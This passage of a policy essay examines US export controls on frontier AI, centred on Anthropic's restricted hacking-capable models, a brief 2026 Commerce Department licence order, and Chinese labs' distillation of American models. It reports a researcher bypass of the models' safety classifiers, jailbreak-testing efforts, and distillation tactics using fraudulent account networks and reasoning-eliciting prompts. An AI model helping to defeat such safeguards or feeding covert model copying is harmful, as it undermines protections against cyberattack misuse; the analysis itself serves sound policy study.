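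### Testing for dangerous capability

The alternative is to measure danger directly, by testing a model on hazardous tasks and restricting it if it does them well. Anthropic did this voluntarily in 2026, without an export rule, to keep the model from attackers in general, not only from China.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. According to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical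 software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers got a similar model. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

A week later it released a stronger model in two versions, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. The two are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. If they detect hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, and did not find one. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic lifted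 the safeguards on hacking for Glasswing partners using Mythos 5.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. By June, Anthropic had found a way to sell the model without its hacking ability, which was no less dangerous than in April. This lets a company keep the yard small without holding back the whole product, but it only works for hosted access. The classifiers are separate from the model, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5.

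The line between restricted and ordinary models moved again within months. In Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5, a cheaper class of model, scored 67.6 percent on a test of hacking scenarios with its safeguards off, ahead of the restricted Mythos 5.1 at 61.7 percent. It was also slightly better at rediscovering known flaws. By then, a rule that named Mythos 5.1 would have restricted the model that scored lower on both tests.

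Since October, Anthropic has put more weight on checking users. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, each covering several models. Individuals can apply for the lowest tier with a government identity document and use it for defensive work such as analysing malware. The middle tier is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks on their own systems. The highest covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for it.

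Capability testing catches a small, cheap model that can do serious harm, which a compute limit would miss. It misses dangers that nobody tested for or that testers failed to draw out of the model. It is also a poor measure of general usefulness. A model that can't hack well could still help a Chinese laboratory write code and train its successor, which matters a great deal for preserving a lead. Someone also has to decide which test results should trigger a restriction. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that OpenAI also gives only selected users its strongest hacking models, and that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

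### Weights or hosted use

In the Diffusion Rule, BIS controlled model weights more strictly than hosted use because a single diversion could spread the weights worldwide and give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model can do. Foreign customers could still benefit from American models through hosted access.

This distinction goes out of date more slowly than the others because it depends on how people obtain a model rather than on how good models have become. But it leaves a large gap, since the Diffusion Rule would have added no barrier to a Chinese ministry subscribing to a hosted model or a Chinese laboratory training on its answers.

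Renting out chips makes it harder to separate domestic users from foreign ones. An American cloud company might train a model for a foreign firm's American subsidiary and then hand over the weights. The parent firm could then obtain the model even if it never left the country. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), BIS told cloud companies to treat this as a warning sign and look more closely at who was behind the customer.

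### Location, nationality and ownership

Restricting access by location works much less well for online AI services, whose users can disguise where they are, than for chips, which have to be delivered to an address. A location rule also doesn't cover a Chinese company's offices in other countries, and it blocks foreign tourists in Shanghai, who are not its intended targets.

American export law already takes nationality into account. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. If applied strictly, this rule would have forced American laboratories to get licences for many of their own researchers. BIS avoided that by exempting permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States and the listed allies, whatever their nationality. In June 2026, however, the government applied a nationality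 test worldwide in its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Rules based on ownership can cover a Chinese company's foreign offices. In October 2023 BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to companies anywhere in the world if their headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It later cited reports that Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in places without controls. But a parent-company rule doesn't cover independent middlemen or companies in which a Chinese investor holds a large minority stake. Anthropic's sales rule, which is based on majority Chinese ownership, doesn't cover minority stakes either. China's place on the government's lists hardly changes from year to year, but an exporter's knowledge of a customer can be wrong as soon as that customer is sold or a new company takes its place.

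### Four users, four tests

Suppose three customers want a closed American model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and is very good at hacking. A fourth user, a laboratory in China, is already running a downloaded open-weight model on its own computers. Each column below shows the result of applying one test alone.

| User | Training compute | Dangerous capability | Form of access | Location, nationality or ownership |
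|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm | Restricted | Safeguarded version only, unless vetted | Hosted use allowed, weights refused | Allowed by location, refused by ownership |
| Chinese student in Boston | Restricted | Safeguarded version only, unless vetted | Hosted use allowed, weights refused | Allowed by location, refused by nationality |
| German bank | Restricted | Safeguarded version only, unless vetted | Hosted use allowed, weights refused | Allowed |
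| Laboratory in China with an open-weight model | Restricted on paper if the model is large enough | Too late to withhold | Weights already public | Refused, but no supplier is left to refuse it |

Rules based on compute or capability treat the first three cases alike, because both are properties of the model. Only the last column distinguishes the German bank from the Chinese subsidiary, and the result there depends on which fact about the customer the rule uses.

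The Diffusion Rule combined the tests. It would have let all three customers use the hosted model. The Singapore subsidiary could not have had the weights, because its parent is Chinese. A purely Singaporean company would also have faced a presumption of denial, because Singapore was not on the list of allies. The student would probably have needed a licence to work with the weights in a university laboratory, but not after taking a permanent job at an American AI company. The bank could have held the weights without a licence if it stored them securely.

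Anthropic decides these cases differently. It refuses the Singapore subsidiary any model because of its ownership. The bank can buy Fable and can apply to the verification programme to test its own defences. If it wants to attack the systems that move money between banks, it needs the top tier, where the US government takes part in the decision.

None of this restricts the laboratory in China. BIS deliberately exempted published weights and models trained further from them with up to about 2 × 10²⁵ additional operations, or more for very large models. That leaves controls on hardware. When BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, it warned the public about the possible consequences of allowing American chips to be used to train or run Chinese models.

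### Does the yard keep growing?

Critics of "small yard, high fence" say that officials keep adding to the yard. Paul Triolo, as mentioned earlier, thinks it was enormous from the beginning. BIS's own account of what it added to the original chip controls, up to January 2025, gives the critics plenty to work with:

- October 2023: new technical limits for chips, more countries, and the parent-company rule.
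- December 2024: high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips depend on), more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and software for designing chips or improving the equipment.
- January 2025: advanced chips for every country in the world, with exceptions, and the weights of the strongest closed models.

The government has since extended the restrictions to the chips covered by the letters of April 2025, two named models in June 2026, and data centres serving Chinese companies in November. But it dropped the worldwide chip licence and the control on model weights before anyone had to comply, and it eased its policy on Nvidia's H200 in January 2026.

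BIS replies that AI changes quickly and that it updated its rules so they would "remain as targeted and effective as possible". This is convincing for some of the additions. Nvidia had redesigned its chips to fit under the 2022 limits, so keeping the original restriction effective meant changing the limits. Memory belongs with the chips because training and running large models depend on it. Controlling these items in 2022 would have made the first list longer without changing the policy much.

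Better technology is a poor defence of the worldwide licence, because it did not force officials to adopt the licence's new and wider purpose. BIS had previously argued that even a few advanced chips could help certain foreign militaries. In January 2025 it set out to decide where in the world anyone could build the largest clusters of chips, partly to maintain American leadership in AI. The Trump administration's complaint about putting dozens of countries in a second tier was fair on this point.

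Some of the growth requires no new decision, because BIS's main chip limits, like the compute limit for models, are fixed. More chips will cross them as ordinary hardware improves, unless officials raise the limits.

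## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreigner, anywhere in the world, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both three days earlier. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards on hacking. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The department withdrew the order after eighteen days, before any court had ruled on its legality.

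### The letter, the shutdown and the return

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the requirement through an unpublished is-informed letter. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting the models or releasing them to a foreigner inside the United States, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter, reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

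The Commerce Department sends such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters normally concern particular buyers, but Lutnick's covered every foreign user of the two models, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An online account usually gives a provider an email address, a payment card and a rough location, none of which establishes citizenship. Business accounts are even harder to check because, as Greenberg Traurig points out, companies build models into sales software,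 coding tools and automated agents, which send requests for whoever is using them. An account in Ohio might serve teams in both Ohio and Bangalore. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night, including Americans, and left its older models running.

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A Bloomberg report in Fortune (2026) quotes him calling them "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them, all US-based companies or federal agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic.

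On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on future model releases, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 went back online worldwide the next day.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of vetted partners |
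| 12 June | Nobody, although the order allowed Americans | Nobody, although the order allowed Americans |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved American organisations, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 1 July | Users worldwide | A set of American organisations, while Anthropic and the government discussed adding others |

Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, therefore came back first. This is understandable, because officials could read the list of organisations that would get it, while the safety of Fable 5 depended on software safeguards that they had come to doubt.

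### The reported bypass

The government has not published its reasons, so the fullest account comes from Anthropic, the company it was restricting. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, draws on press reports and describes a more serious concern, that the method gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working attacks.

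Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that the flaws were minor and already known. When it tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If those results are right, the bypass gave Chinese hackers nothing they could not get in China. The exposed ability would then fail Samm Sacks's test, which requires that no supplier in a country without similar controls be able to offer it.

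Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the finding down, though, and its tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had obtained, so they could not measure how much more a determined attacker might get by developing the method further. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. An official who heard of a first bypass within three days of the release might reasonably have worried that others would follow.

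The best outside support for Anthropic comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. By Anthropic's account, its researchers tried the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The fix was also modest. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often than before.

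A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

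The underlying disagreement was about how serious a jailbreak must be before a company has to withdraw a product. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models over narrow ones would halt new releases across the industry. It later proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first, because weaker models did equally well. Such a scale would have helped in June, but a government may not want to adopt one drafted by the companies it would apply to.

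Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was not restricted, although according to Anthropic it could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable do. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. This suggests the administration was worried about strong hacking models in general, though it does not explain why only Anthropic received a formal order.

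Anthropic had also spent two months telling the public how dangerous the underlying model was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes an early reaction from Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves." Girnus added that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as the 1990s controls on encryption, had mostly failed. The comparison is weaker for hosted models, because anyone with a copy of an encryption program could pass it on, whereas Anthropic switched off Fable 5 everywhere in an evening.

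### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown sets out.

The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on exports of dual-use goods. Section 4817(b)(1) (US Code numbering) lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security, even before it has written a full rule. Because the power is not limited to particular countries, it could in principle support a worldwide requirement. Its weak point is procedure. In a letter of 18 June, members of the House asked whether, before identifying the models as an emerging technology, the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the law requires (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

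The second ground is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It allows BIS to send is-informed letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks that the models' reported hacking abilities give the risk a factual basis. But the regulation concerns listed countries' intelligence services, and the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

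Both powers also apply only to things that BIS can control. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information required to develop, produce or use an item, such as the blueprint of a restricted machine. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered a model's weights, which a company can at least send abroad as a file. Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves, and Mayer Brown points out that he did not identify any item that people need these models to make or use. The definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, so the word cannot have been meant to cover AI models like these.

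### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When a user in Berlin asks Fable 5 a question, only text crosses the border. For seventeen years BIS had told companies that this kind of remote use was generally not an export of the software or computing power involved.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) took this view in January 2009, when a company asked about customers who rent computing power over the internet. It reasoned that the provider was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", so the service fell outside the regulations. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. It still needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or missiles in certain countries.

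Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a law firm, explains that in a second opinion, in 2011, BIS did not require deemed-export licences for foreign administrators who maintain a provider's cloud systems, because a provider that exports nothing to its customers does not export anything to those administrators either. Lutnick's order, by contrast, covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The two cases differ somewhat, since model developers may work with a model's weights and code, and showing those to a foreigner looks much more like an ordinary deemed export.

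The opinion closest to the June case dates from November 2014. A company wanted to let foreign customers use software on its servers without downloading it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concludes that "there is no export of software" in such a case. The company could even let foreign governments use certain encryption programs that it would have needed a licence to send them. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, wrote soon afterwards that the three opinions together fully explained how American companies could legally serve foreign customers from the cloud. All three were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

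The government can draw part of its response from the 2014 opinion, in which BIS added that "there may be export of technology" even when no software leaves the country. In the 2009 case, customers ran their own programs on rented machines and got their own results back, whereas a Fable 5 customer receives material the model generates, which might include information the customer did not have and could not lawfully import. BIS also warned in 2009 that different facts might change its answer.

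This argument supports a narrower rule than Lutnick's, which required a licence for any use of the models. If the export is the model's output, a working attack on a power grid might need a licence, but a summary of a rental contract would not.

The opinions did not exempt cloud services from all controls. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Treasury Department, which runs American sanctions, could restrict services to blocked persons or embargoed countries even where BIS did not. Such sanctions can target named people, which is closer to what a government worried about Chinese military intelligence would want.

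Congress has been considering a more direct solution, the House's *Remote Access Security Act*, which would add "remote access" to the Export Control Reform Act alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. The term would cover a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location, if the commerce secretary determines that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. According to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026), the Commerce Department could then require licences for foreigners who use controlled technology through the cloud. The secretary would have to inform two congressional committees of planned rules but would not need their approval.

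Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is sensible but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already claims. The bill would also leave part of the June dispute unresolved, because it applies to items already under American jurisdiction and BIS would still have to show that a model is such an item. The bill doesn't name China or exempt allies. Under it, a commerce secretary could write a rule for Chinese laboratories alone, or repeat the June order on firmer legal ground.

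### A small yard with every ally outside the fence

The order covered only two models and imposed a licence requirement backed by criminal penalties, which matches the "small yard, high fence" formula. But the formula doesn't specify which countries to restrict. Jake Sullivan aimed it at China, while Lutnick's order applied equally to China, Canada and Britain, whose AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

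The AI Diffusion Rule had done nearly the opposite, favouring allies and leaving hosted use unrestricted. Kahn reports that Dean Ball, who worked briefly in the Trump administration, could not see how an administration that favoured selling advanced chips to China could also want to stop Britain from using the best American models.

The order probably did little to restrict China's access further. Anthropic already refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies, so most of the customers the letter newly excluded came from other countries. The order may even have helped China. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected an order covering foreign employees to persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home. Eighteen days is too short to test his prediction, and the exemption of 26 June removed the immediate problem for Anthropic's staff.

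A nationality rule for online accounts works only if the provider verifies who its users are. Without verification, a rule that admits Germans would also admit a Chinese intelligence officer posing as a customer in Frankfurt. This is an argument for the order's wide scope, but the officer could pose as a customer in Chicago just as easily. A provider that can verify its users has much less need to treat a German bank and a Chinese ministry alike.

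Lutnick's second letter replaced the nationality test for Mythos 5 with a list of approved organisations, which was more practical to enforce because a provider knows which accounts belong to them. The restriction still had little to do with China. A foreign engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 again, but a British engineer at a British company could not. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes from the episode that the United States can withdraw access within days and without regard to alliances.

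### What governs foreign access now

No published American rule requires a licence for ordinary foreign use of a hosted frontier model. The remaining controls are voluntary arrangements, one company's commitments, and the possibility of another letter.

The voluntary process is older than the dispute. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Anthropic released the models. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials had 60 days to design the process, which was to work as follows:

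1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

This part of the president's order involves foreigners only at the last step, when an ally's bank or hospital gets early access if the developer and the government choose it. The president also stated that nothing in this part authorised a mandatory licence for releasing new models. Ten days later, Lutnick sent a letter demanding a licence. He relied on other laws, so he did not strictly contradict the president, but a developer who had read the order would have had little reason to expect the demand.

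The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed how such a process could work without a letter. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider release. The government had just forced a competitor's product offline, which gave OpenAI strong reasons to volunteer.

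Anthropic's commitments go further than the executive order. For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, the company promised the government early access to the safeguards as well as the model. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. Anthropic wants Congress to turn such arrangements into binding rules for every frontier developer. Until then, they bind only Anthropic, and the Commerce Department could presumably bring back the licence requirement if it thought the company had broken its commitments.

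The courts have not settled how far that power extends. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. Legion had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Anthropic did not join the case. Legion dropped it after the models came back, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The judge therefore never decided whether hosted use can be an export.

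Congress has not settled the question either. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sent the bill to its banking committee, where it remained in August. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

BIS did write a new rule in November, but it concerns chips. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The licence applies to the shipment, so BIS did not have to declare remote use an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows but does not entirely overturn the position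 BIS took in 2009. If officials had been confident in the legal theory behind the June letter, they could have regulated chip rentals directly.

In the same rule, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier. This also ended the licence requirement for the weights of the strongest closed models. A German bank can therefore use Fable 5 without US government permission. A Chinese bank cannot buy access because of Anthropic's own sales policy.

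## How companies exclude Chinese users, and copying through model outputs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all keep their hosted models out of mainland China, although no published American rule requires it. Each company decides where to sell, how closely to check its customers, and what they may do with the answers.

### What the companies' terms exclude

Anthropic does not sell to customers inside China, and Google leaves the mainland off the list of places where it offers its Gemini models. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that OpenAI's products are also unavailable there. All three companies restrict the use of their models to build rival ones. OpenAI's terms allow some exceptions and Anthropic's require permission, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation.

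AI companies differ over whether to serve Chinese-owned companies in other countries. In September 2025 Anthropic announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that it would refuse them. The rule covers organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of a place where Anthropic does not sell, "regardless of where they operate". That includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in such a place. For example, a Singapore firm would be refused if its owner in the Cayman Islands were a subsidiary of a Shanghai company. The wording also allows Anthropic to refuse a firm that a Chinese shareholder controls with a smaller stake, but 50 percent is the only threshold it gives.

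Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, regardless of what its staff want or where they work. It also feared that subsidiaries would use Claude to help their parent companies build competing models. According to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), the ban could affect hundreds of millions in revenue.

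These terms apply to weak models as well as strong ones. A Chinese company can buy neither Anthropic's small Haiku models nor Fable 5, although it can download Chinese models that are better than Haiku. An American provider can withhold a model without showing that it is dangerous, and it can drop the policy as easily as it adopted it. The exclusion is also incomplete, because OpenAI and Google publish some open-weight models that people in China can download.

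### Foreign models under Chinese rules

China would keep most of these products from its public even if American companies wanted to sell them. Its Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public on the mainland, including from abroad. If a foreign service does not comply, the Cyberspace Administration can have other agencies block it. The country's internet filters block ChatGPT and Claude.

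The Measures do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese laboratory that uses Claude internally therefore breaks Anthropic's terms but not the Measures. AsiaOne found that government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through industry, though they do not instruct companies to copy American models.

### Where the checks fail

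Location is the easiest customer detail for a provider to check and for a customer to hide. A provider sees only the last computer that a request passed through, so an intermediary in another country can hide that a request came from China. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts that served Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

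Payment details and identity documents are harder to fake than a location, but intermediaries sell those too. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans users who fail to provide it. This probably deters casual users, but it works less well against a business that supplies false or borrowed identities. It doesn't work at all when the intermediary has stolen a legitimate customer's login, because the identity on file is genuine.

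An online sign-up form rarely shows who owns the customer. Anthropic says that MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, resold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. A rule about ownership works best against companies that answer truthfully, and companies running covert operations are less likely to do so.

Monitoring use can catch customers who passed every earlier check, but only after they have started using the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy the model with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic later banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool. The company now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act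 against all the accounts together.

Only part of this trade's revenue comes from copying. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a grey market whose customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, some of whom pay 70 to 90 percent less than Anthropic's official prices. Resellers can afford these discounts partly because they also sell records of their customers' conversations to Chinese model developers. Uren concludes that American efforts to break up such a profitable market will have limited effect.

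Some excluded users reached Claude without trying to. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling them and presented the answers as Kimi's. One of those customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, wanted help analysing surveillance video of a single person. Anthropic had adopted its ownership rule to prevent uses like this.

### How distillation works

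Developers distil their own models all the time, usually to make a cheaper version of a large one. When they copy from a competitor's hosted model, they can normally see only the text it returns, not its weights. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The developer collects questions, often ones whose answers a program can check, such as coding problems.
2. The stronger model, called the teacher, answers them.
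3. The developer throws out bad answers and tidies the rest.
4. The developer trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's answers.

The last step is the same next-token training that produced the student in the first place. If x is a question and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

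where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The loss is high when the teacher's wording surprises the student and falls towards zero as the student learns to predict it.

Distillation can use little training data. AsiaOne describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model and ended up with 10,750 bilingual training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

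The most valuable material for copying is the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, because it shows the student model how to reach that answer. Anthropic usually gives customers only a summary of this reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports a test in which Anthropic compared training on full reasoning with training on summaries. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8 percent. Summaries therefore make copying less effective, but a student model can still learn a good deal from them.

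A strong model can also help train another through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. The strong model can write the tasks and score the attempts without supplying answers to imitate. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in this way.

### Why copying looks like ordinary use

In its February post, Anthropic described a prompt similar to ones it had seen in these campaigns. It asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Honest customers might ask for the same thing, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

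Volume and repetition are still imperfect signs of copying. A company that sorts insurance claims or tests its own software may also send a huge number of nearly identical requests, and a laboratory that buys conversation records need not send any. If a student in Shanghai asks a reseller's version of Claude to fix a program, the exchange becomes training data only when the reseller sells it, and no monitoring system could predict that sale from the question. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought such records, while Xiaomi replayed its own users' coding sessions through Claude. Xiaomi's requests looked like ordinary programming work because real programmers had written them.

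### What American companies have alleged

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of covert copying in February 2026. Anthropic named three laboratories and counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it complained to American lawmakers about Alibaba. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) puts that campaign at nearly 29 million exchanges and 25,000 accounts. The September report named seven laboratories, and the table compares the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to each.

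| Laboratory | February 2026 post | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
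| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named without a count |
| SenseTime | Not named | Named without a count |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and the periods differ too much to calculate a growth rate. The June figure for Alibaba covers 22 April to 5 June, so the 151 million presumably includes part of it.

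Anthropic attributed the February campaigns by comparing internet addresses, technical details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them, sometimes with confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. It would be surprising if all these specific claims were mistaken, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot repeat the attribution.

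The US government has since made the same accusation. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models they copied. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

The best evidence independent of the accusers comes from China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, and AsiaOne's report on them describes an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used OpenAI's models to generate training material for small Qwen models. This confirms that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, but not the alleged fraudulent accounts or totals, which researchers have little reason to describe in a paper.

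### The replies from China

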